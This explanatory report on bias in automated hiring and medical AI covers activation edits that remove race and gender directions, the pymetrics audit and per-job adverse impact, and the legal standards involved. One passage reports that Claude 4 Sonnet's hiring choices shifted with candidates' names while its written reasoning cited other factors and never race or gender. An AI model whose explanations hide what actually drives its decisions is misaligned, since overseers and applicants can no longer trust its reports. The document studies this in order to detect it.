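Removing names from résumés did not remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymised résumés. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, and two mostly White ones of broadly similar standing in the same cities, Georgetown University and Emory University. With Meta's details in the prompt, all four downloadable models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges, by 2.3 to 7.6 points on average.

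A college also suggests prestige and social background, so this test alone cannot prove that the models were responding to race. The remedy described below is better evidence because it targeted race using examples unrelated to these colleges and still removed most of the gap.

Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had chosen Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often in one setting. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the candidate had about 20 years of experience, mostly in government. The model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams", describing those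 skills as transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", citing the government background and an outdated résumé format.

Other models discuss demographic details more often. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models released in 2025 and found that Grok 4.1 Fast often did so. For one race-related feature, it discussed these details in 67.5% of responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was only weakly correlated with bias in the answers. An explanation that doesn't mention race is therefore poor evidence of fairness, though a mention of race may be a useful warning.

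### Editing the model's activations

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Their method is a form of projection, like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word vectors. Karvonen and Marks applied its four steps at every layer.

1. Run the model on examples that differ in race, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$. Do the same for gender.
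2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $u$ for race and another for gender.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u\right)$$

4. When the model reads a résumé, shift every activation $v$ to the midpoint along both directions:

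$$v' = v - \sum_{d \,\in\, \{\text{race, gender}\}} (v \cdot u_d - b_d)\,u_d$$

For example, if the group averages along the race direction are 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4. Activations at 5.5 and 2.3 along that direction both move to 4. Ordinary projection would move both to zero. In early trials, projecting to zero damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

The table shows the gap in favour of Black candidates before and after the edit, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means White candidates did better.

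| Model | Names, with Meta's details | Names, with General Motors' details and top-10% rule | Colleges, with Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (January 2025) | 11.6 → −0.6 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B (March 2025) | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B (March 2025) | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B (June 2024) | 2.1 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 |

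Across race and gender, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. This is good evidence that a targeted fix can generalise, because the researchers found the directions using short artificial examples, yet the edit worked on real résumés, with two employers' texts, and when a college was the only clue to race.

The 2.5-point limit applies to averages, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. When instructed to check for hidden assumptions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by half a point or less for Mistral and Gemma-2, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

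The edit also changed how many people got interviews. These are the average rates with Meta's details.

| Model | Black candidates, before → after | White candidates, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 45.5% → 32.7% | 33.9% → 33.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 58.6% → 67.1% | 48.3% → 66.9% |

Mistral's gap closed because fewer Black candidates got interviews, while Gemma-3 12B selected more candidates from both groups. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the Gemma-3 12B result, because both groups ended up with higher rates than the better-treated group had originally. The résumés come with no record of who deserved an interview, so the study cannot show which rates are right. An employer who adopted the edit would need to check the quality of the shortlist as well as the gap.

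The remedy covered race (Black or White) and gender (male or female). Karvonen and Marks did not test it on other ethnic groups, non-binary people, age, disability or pregnancy. The remedy also requires access to a model's activations, which companies using a commercial model through its provider usually lack. The hiring task was still simplified, since the prompts contained no detailed job descriptions.

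### Other groups, and cues nobody had listed

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore, found a different pattern of bias. The researchers wrote 100 résumés without names and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. They asked 18 models to score the résumés and recorded how often each group's versions got the top score for a job. Chinese men generally ranked highest and Malay women lowest. When the models instead compared each version with the original résumé, Indian candidates did worst.

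The models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from these details. For Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), accuracy fell from 97% to 13% when the researchers removed the languages. Some hobbies might reasonably matter to an employer, such as a robotics club for an engineer, but none of the jobs required a particular language. In a follow-up where only the language differed, the Chinese version won most often in all four models tested. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, so the gaps show what the models can respond to and do not estimate discrimination in real hiring.

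Asking a model to explain itself did not reliably make it fairer in that study. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups widened slightly.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for biases without listing them in advance. Their system asks a language model to suggest features that might affect a decision, then edits applications to add or remove each one. The system reports a feature if adding or removing it changes decisions significantly and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions. On the résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study, it found gaps of about 3 to 5 points, again in favour of women and Black candidates. It also found that QwQ-32B (March 2025) favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job did not call for it.

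In a loan task, both Gemma-3 models favoured applicants with good English by 3.5 to 4.8 points and applicants who wrote formally by 3.3 to 4.4. A test limited to race and gender would miss these preferences, which could disadvantage immigrants or people with less schooling. Whether they are unfair depends on the task, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgement to the user. When they tested their detection system on a model with secretly planted biases, it found 85% of them. The system can find only biases that its language model suggests.

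*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested a language model on mortgage applications with Black and White names and reported that its decisions were fair but its internal processing was biased. Such a model could pass a simple fairness test and then make biased decisions when the prompt changes. None of these hiring and lending studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Moving a medical model to another hospital

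In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila labelled seven distractions in skin photographs, including rulers, hair and ink marks, and tried to train a network to ignore them. They tested it on images where the distractions were linked to the opposite diagnosis from the one in training. Debiasing raised the network's score for ranking malignant lesions above harmless ones only from 44.7% to 51.4%, where 50% is no better than guessing. They concluded that the debiasing methods of the time were not ready for this task.

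In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of methods that worked well at the original hospital. They trained 3,456 models to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of disease, using chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 images from Boston. Without any fix, a model missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. Group DRO and a method that removes demographic information could close that gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

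The researchers then tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, they checked whether the models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere.

| Relationship between fairness in Boston and elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative: models fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere | 5 |
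| Weakly positive (correlation below 0.5) | 3 |
| More strongly positive | 8 |

For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so fairness in Boston was an excellent guide to fairness elsewhere. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50. Overall accuracy carried over well in every case, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would have had no warning. Only two of the six collections recorded race, so the results for race depend on a single outside collection.

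A model's fairness changes when the move harms one group more than another. If $L_g$ is the error rate for group $g$, then

$$L_1^{\text{new}} - L_2^{\text{new}} = \left(L_1^{\text{old}} - L_2^{\text{old}}\right) + \left(\Delta L_1 - \Delta L_2\right)$$

where $\Delta L_g$ is the change in that group's error rate. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an ordinary model, without any fairness fix, that they trained on CheXpert, a Californian collection, and moved to the Boston data. In California, it wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost exactly the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving a significant gap of 3.2 points. Equal error rates at the first hospital gave no protection against the second change.

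Across 42 combinations of outside collection, diagnosis and attribute, models whose internal representations contained the least demographic information had smaller gaps on average than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. As in the hiring study, removing information inside the model generalised better than a fix judged only by its results in the original test. This is an average, so a hospital would still have to test the chosen model on its own patients.

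Later studies suggest the difficulty remains. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that a newer X-ray model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients across five collections, with larger gaps than radiologists showed. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) compared two fixes for models that learn from X-rays and text together. One improved race fairness by 33.8% over the unmodified model at first, but by only 14.1% after transfer learning. The paper's own fix still improved it by 31.9% after transfer learning.

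*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can create new bias. One of its experiments uses CheXpert images after deleting half of those showing women with the disease, which widens the difference in disease rates between men and women. The models are trained and tested on the same altered data, so the experiment does not show what would happen at another hospital.

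## A case from hiring: debiased models that still showed racial disparities

The hiring experiments described so far used altered résumés, and nobody's job depended on the results. Records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers, show how debiased models treated millions of real people. The company compared racial groups' pass rates before releasing a model and paid outside researchers to check that it did so properly. For some jobs, its models still recommended Black applicants much less often than other applicants.

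### How pymetrics built its models

Applicants to a pymetrics client played online games based on psychological experiments. The games were meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning ability, and nobody could win or lose them. According to *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), the employer first had successful employees in the same role, typically 50 to 100 of them, play the games. A model then learned to distinguish their play from that of other people in pymetrics's database. Applicants therefore scored well if they played like these employees.

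The model never received an applicant's race or sex. pymetrics used that information only for testing, on a separate "bias group" of earlier players who had volunteered it. This group usually contained more than 10,000 people, with equal proportions from each protected group. The company searched for a combination of game features that predicted well and also satisfied the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection issued in 1978. If $s_g$ is the share of group $g$ that a procedure selects, the group's impact ratio is

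$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{\max_h s_h}$$

where the denominator is the selection rate of the most selected group. An impact ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. pymetrics required every group to score at least 0.8 in the bias group, both when the model passed the top half of players and when it passed the top 30%. If no model qualified, the company released none.

This turned a rule for examining past decisions into a target for building new models. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule*, explain that the legal test checks whether a practice has already put a group at a disadvantage. They argue that using such a test as a training objective raises new concerns, including that developers may game it. A model can also barely meet the target. If its ratio is 0.82 in the bias group, a small difference between that group and the real applicants can push the ratio below 0.8.

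The company's own researchers published favorable average results for 60 models that had screened about 400,000 candidates for 26 employers. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates compared with White ones, 0.97 for Hispanic candidates compared with White ones, and 0.98 for women compared with men. But the Black–White ratio had a standard deviation of 0.10 across models, so several models could have had ratios below 0.8.

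### What the outside researchers checked

In the summer of 2020, Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University audited the process. pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university and paid before it saw the findings. The auditors kept their tests secret from the company and could publish unfavourable results after giving it 30 days to fix any problems. They investigated five questions.

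| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | No |
| Could a client get a biased model through by supplying manipulated data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Could an employee release a biased model? | The software did not prevent it, but a second data scientist had to review a checklist of more than 100 questions |
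| Could the handling of missing data distort the fairness test? | Groups differed in how much data was missing, but other ways of filling the gaps barely changed the result |

The auditors examined the files for seven completed models. pymetrics picked five at random from recent projects and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test. Only the seventh came with the data used to build and test it, so most of the audit focused on that model.

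In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed their audit. They confirmed that the process produced models that satisfied the four-fifths rule for race and sex. They also stated that they had agreed not to question the choice of that rule or to test combined groups such as Black women, and that they had not investigated whether the games measured anything that mattered for the job.

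The audit covered only testing before release, which used the bias group and not the people who applied for a particular job, and this omission turned out to be important. Suppose a model recommends 50% of White people and 45% of Black people in the bias group, for a ratio of 0.9. If the applicants for a certain job play the games differently, the model might recommend 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. pymetrics told the auditors that it repeated the test on real applicants after release and replaced any model that failed. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard but did not audit it.

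### One ratio for everyone or one for each job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later used the records of real applicants. pymetrics supplied the data and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but could not veto or edit their findings. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. A model had scored each application between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as a recommendation, as pymetrics did in its own published work. Hiring managers were unlikely to consider applicants who scored lower, since the average position drew 2,404 applications.

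Across all positions together, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, the most selected group. The impact ratio was therefore

$$\frac{52.5}{58.3} \approx 0.90$$

which is comfortably above 0.8. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were about 0.91 and 0.97. An auditor who looked only at these figures would have found no adverse impact, just as the company's own researchers had found none.

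But nobody applies to all positions together. The federal guidelines assess each job separately, and combining jobs can hide a disparity. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With made-up numbers, that could look like this:

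| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.92 |

The good result for the warehouse job offsets the bad one for the finance job, but this does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

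Pooling applicants across jobs can hide a disparity even when every job has one. Suppose a model recommends 80% of White applicants and 62% of Black applicants for one job, and 40% and 31% for another. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is about 0.78 for both jobs. If White applicants split evenly between the two jobs but 80% of Black applicants apply for the first, the overall rates are 60% and 55.8%, and the ratio rises to 0.93. Black applicants appear to do almost as well only because a larger share of them applied for the job with the higher recommendation rates.

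### Separating disparities from chance

A low ratio in a single position may be an accident, especially when few people applied. Adverse impact therefore requires a statistically significant difference as well as a ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues compared each group's selection rate $s_g$ with that of the most selected group, $s_{g'}$, using

$$z_g = \frac{s_{g'} - s_g}{\sqrt{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})\left(\dfrac{1}{n_g} + \dfrac{1}{n_{g'}}\right)}}$$

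where $n_g$ and $n_{g'}$ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of both groups combined. A difference counts as significant if $z_g$ is at least 1.96. For the finance job in the table, $\hat{p}$ is 0.5 and $z_g$ is about 2.8, so the job shows adverse impact. With only 20 applicants in each group and the same rates, $z_g$ would be about 1.3, and it would not.

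In the pooled records, the 5.8-point gap between Black and White applicants is far too large to be due to chance, because each group submitted well over 100,000 applications. But the ratio is 0.90, so the gap doesn't meet both conditions in this definition of adverse impact.

Testing hundreds of positions creates a further problem. If a test wrongly flags 5% of positions that have no real disparity, it will flag about 39 out of 772 such positions. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. It ranks the tests by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, starting with the smallest. With $m$ tests, it finds the last one in the ranking for which

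$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and treats that test and all those before it as significant. With 772 tests, the threshold is about 0.00006 for the first in the ranking and 0.0065 for the hundredth.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
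| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The last column uses the corrected results. The 10.6% for Black applicants is 82 of the 772 positions with enough data to test, not of all 1,746. These positions attracted a disproportionate number of applications, so they drew 39,986 applications from Black people, or 25.9% of the total. Looking at people instead of applications, 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. (Stanford HAI's summary says that 26% of Black applicants did, but in the paper that figure refers to applications.)

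The uncorrected figures are also useful. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a regulator may investigate one employer at a time, which makes the number of other positions researchers tested less relevant. Without the correction, more than one in six tested positions would show adverse impact against Black applicants.

If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people. Asian applicants account for most of that total because many more of them applied.

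Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the problem. Among computing and mathematical jobs, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet 16.7% of the positions showed adverse impact after correction. In sales jobs, the share was only 3.1%. So an employer could not have learned much about its own model from the vendor's average, or even from an average for similar jobs.

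The models showed much less disparity by sex, with adverse impact against women in 1.75% of positions and against men in 0.1%. But when the researchers compared groups defined by both race and sex, which the 2020 audit had left out, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Some of the increase over the figure for all Black applicants may come from the method, because comparing more groups makes it more likely that one has a very high selection rate.

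These findings are consistent with the audit, which established that the company applied its test correctly to the bias group. Bommasani and colleagues instead measured outcomes for actual applicants. The models received only game results, so those results must have differed between racial groups in ways that affected the scores, even without any obvious proxy such as a postcode. The records do not show whether pymetrics later detected and replaced the 82 affected models, or why its checks on real applicants had not prevented the disparities.

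### Applicants rejected everywhere

When many employers use one vendor, a rejected applicant may get much the same assessment at the next company. This was partly by design at pymetrics, which let applicants play its games only once every 330 days and reused their results for any other application in that period. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other, though few people applied to both.

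Bommasani and colleagues tested whether rejections clustered on the same people more than chance would predict. If an applicant applies to $k$ positions with selection rates $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and the decisions are independent, then

$$P(\text{rejected by all}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} (1 - s_j)$$

The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each position independently rejected that share, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, but 10% were. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with less than 0.02% under the same calculation. The researchers based their predictions on each position's actual rejection rate, and the share of applicants rejected from every position was higher than predicted for every number of applications. But only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people.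 Most applicants (84%) applied to just one position.

The researchers argue that this clustering may be specific to screening by a single vendor. They reanalysed an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what we would expect if the companies had decided independently.

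That comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, apart from the characteristics under study. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, so some would be rejected more often than chance predicts even if every employer judged them carefully on its own. The pymetrics data contain no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so nobody can tell how much of the clustering comes from the shared vendor.

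A simulation examined whether these people were simply applying for the wrong jobs. Pymetrics used 495 models to score 939 applicants from a random sample. Each was recommended by at least 52 models, so none was unsuitable for every position. In the simulation, people applied only to positions connected to their own through shared applicants. An applicant would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

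Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms exclude more people from work. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though sharing one may change which ten. With a shared algorithm, the first employer hires the top-ranked candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that passing an initial screen is worth little to someone who never gets the job.

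Their argument is a good reason not to treat the rate of universal rejection as a measure of unemployment. It is a weaker objection to the finding on race, which concerns who gets through, not how many. They also show that a shared algorithm can make the exclusion of a whole social group more or less likely, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm makes all the decisions. The pymetrics case supports this, since the researchers could follow applicants across 156 employers only because one company held all the records.

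### What the records cannot show

The analysis of adverse impact leaves out the applicants who did not state their race, about 60% of the total, and positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they have undercounted the affected positions and applicants. That is reasonable for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't, and positions with few applicants may differ from those with many.

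The applicants came from many countries. Only 16% listed the United States, more than half listed no country, and the most common city was London. The researchers judged the 82 positions by the four-fifths rule, an American standard that may not legally apply to some of them.

The data also end in 2022, and another company acquired pymetrics in August of that year. These data cover game-based models from one vendor, so they are not direct evidence about the language models now used to read résumés. They also don't show whom the employers interviewed or hired.

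In American law, adverse impact opens an inquiry but does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination. An employer can defend a selection procedure by showing that it measures something the job requires, and a challenger can respond that an equally good alternative would have had less effect on the group. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for overlooking such distinctions and building the 0.8 threshold into popular fairness software as if it were the whole law.

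Bommasani and colleagues could not investigate either of the later steps because they had no evidence of how well the games predicted job performance and no access to the alternative models that pymetrics might have used. They also had no measure of applicants' qualifications, so nobody can say how many of the 40,833 additional applications would have come from people able to do the job. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) nevertheless describes them as coming from "qualified" candidates.

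### What the law asks auditors to measure

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias, using impact ratios. But the city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor past data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all of it. Such an audit would have given pymetrics a ratio of about 0.90 for Black applicants and revealed none of the 82 positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately.

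Many employers may never have had an audit. The law lets them decide whether their tools fall within its scope, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that this makes it hard to tell a company that is breaking the law from one that has concluded it is exempt. By early November 2024, researchers could find public bias audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies reportedly used software to track applicants. Not all such software makes automated decisions, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that audits will not produce accountability without specific standards and a regulator to enforce them.

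The federal standard is now in dispute. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits intentional discrimination in employment and also restricts neutral practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group (disparate impact). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. It argued that they pressure employers to discriminate by race, because an employer could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever its intentions. The opinion covers the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to the law firm Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice "Declares" EEOC's Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*.

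National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains that the opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. Employers can therefore still be liable for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act, as the law firm Crowell points out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

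Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops testing may miss a disparity for which a court could still hold it liable. But one that tests and then changes its model to equalise pass rates across racial groups, as pymetrics did, may face the objection that it took race into account.

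In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach. Burrows argues that disparate-impact law applies the right test to any screening tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires. The 2020 auditors and Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether the games did.

State law may matter more if federal agencies withdraw. California regulators say the state's existing discrimination laws apply to automated hiring decisions, PYMNTS reported in July 2026, so an employer cannot escape liability by blaming the software. Legislators were also considering bills that would require testing and more transparency from employers and developers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in San Francisco was considering whether a software vendor could itself be liable under California law for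 how its algorithms screen applicants for employers, according to HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, which imposes duties on the companies that supply them and the employers that use them. Bommasani and colleagues say these duties begin on 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date is in force. The four-fifths rule is not part of European law, but the researchers suggest that their method of testing each position could help companies manage the risks of such hiring systems.

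## What a rigorous fairness audit would have to cover

A fairness audit is a documented check of whether a system treats or affects specified groups unfairly, using stated measures and conditions. The 2020 audit of pymetrics meets this definition, but it did not cover real applicants, so it could not reveal disparities among them. A more rigorous audit would follow eight steps, roughly in this order.

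| Step | What the auditor does | A problem this would catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision and the harms | Writes down what the system decides, about whom, and which mistakes hurt them | A false positive that lengthens a prison sentence, counted like one that brings extra medical care | Time, including talks with the people affected |
| 2. Check the label | Compares the label with a better measure of what the decision is for | Medical cost used in place of medical need | New data on outcomes |
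| 3. List groups and combinations | Names the attributes and combinations to test before seeing results | Equal rates by race and by sex, but low rates for Black women | Demographic data and larger samples |
| 4. Search for cues nobody has named | Looks for features that change decisions, then alters each one alone | A watermark that a model uses to recognise cartons | Computing, and people to judge the edits |
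| 5. Measure before and after the fix | Tests every listed dimension on both versions of the model | A fix for one bias that makes another worse | Double the testing |
| 6. Report absolute results | Gives each group's rates and numbers beside the gaps | Levelling down | Very little |
| 7. Test in realistic conditions | Uses the real prompts, equipment and cut-offs, and analyses each job or site separately | An anti-bias instruction that fails once the prompt describes the employer | Access to the deployed system, and enough data for each site |
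| 8. Monitor after release | Repeats the measurements on real users and after every change | A model that passes on test players and fails on applicants | A permanent budget |

An audit starts by stating the possible harms, because they determine which numbers matter later. A lender, for example, can refuse someone who would have repaid, or lend to someone who then falls into debt. The auditor has to ask borrowers as well as the lender about these mistakes, then decide how bad each one is. Otherwise, the auditor has no good way to choose between fairness measures that conflict.

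Checking the label can be expensive. A lender learns who repays only among the people it approves, so it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of them and see how many repay. If it gives 300 such people £2,000 each and a quarter repay nothing, the experiment costs £150,000.

The auditor should list the groups before seeing any results, so that nobody can drop one because its results look bad. Checking every combination of attributes may be computationally infeasible, so the auditor has to choose groups based on the likely harm and how many people each group contains.

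Targeted fixes can worsen biases they did not target, which is why Chand and colleagues measured all four kinds of stereotype after every intervention. Auditors likewise need to check different measures of a single bias after a fix. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained networks to predict high incomes from two sets of American census records, then trained versions that had to predict high incomes for men and women at nearly equal rates.

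| Data | Model | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 17.2 points | 7.5 points |
| Adult | With the fix | 0.4 points | 32.3 points |
| California, 2018 | Ordinary | 9.2 points | 2.0 points |
| California, 2018 | With the fix | 2.9 points | 6.1 points |

The fix worked as intended on both datasets, but on the Adult data it more than quadrupled the gap between how often the model correctly identified high-income men and high-income women. Each row describes a single model on benchmark data, so the size of the effect may be unusual. The figures also do not show which sex gained or lost, so auditors should publish each group's results beside the gaps.

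Testing in realistic conditions includes recording numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic, because they can change a verdict. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness tests on the same models with different settings. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose margin of error included the pass mark changed, and none of the other 43 did. The verdicts were divided this way only after the results were known, and most of the changes involved small models. Still, an auditor loses little by recording the settings and reporting such close results as unresolved.

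The more often a company tests for disparities, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If a test has a 5% false-positive rate and is run every month on new applicants, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year when no disparity exists is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Routine checks therefore need a stricter threshold, or a second sample to confirm an alarm.

### Searching for cues that nobody has named

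Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, point out that the attribute people label may not be the one the model uses, so removing the labelled attribute may leave the bias in place. An auditor can look for other cues in the model's mistakes, its weights, or the data it makes predictions on.

The most direct method is to sort errors into "slices", groups that share some feature. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that first predicts concepts people can understand, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the label from them. It finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, clusters the errors by those concepts, and reports which concepts define each cluster.

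The method was tested on four image datasets with known weak groups. The score for each weak group was the share of the ten most typical images in the closest slice that belonged to the group. The average score was between 78% and 100%, compared with 0% to 86% for five other methods on the same kind of network.

The slices also revealed a new correlation in Waterbirds, between a bird's size and its class. In one slice, the network had wrongly predicted that landbirds were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The network classified roughly 80% of landbirds over water correctly, so the background alone could not explain its errors.

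CB-SLICE requires someone to label the concepts first, which limits its usefulness to an auditor. In Waterbirds, the labels covered the background as well as 112 bird features, so the best-known cue was already on the list. Methods that use a separate language model to describe the slices need no such list, but their descriptions can be wrong. For one slice of misclassified women, a rival method gave the keyword "native". Ordinary data also has no correct answer to check the results against. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate these methods, and that researchers often build their own datasets for this purpose.

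Looking at errors works only if the test data contains some. If firefighters appear only in pictures of fire trucks, a model that uses firefighters to recognise fire trucks will make no mistakes. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, avoid this problem by reading candidate cues from the classifier's weights. They start with a model that represents pictures and words in the same space, and set the weights for each class equal to the representation of its name. Training then moves the weights towards whatever helps to predict the class. If $w_k$ is the final set of weights for class $k$, and $m_c$ represents a concept $c$ that is unrelated to any class, the concept's score is

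$$s_{k,c} = w_k \cdot m_c - \min_{k'} \left(w_{k'} \cdot m_c\right)$$

A high score means that the concept counts for class $k$ far more than it does for the class it supports least.

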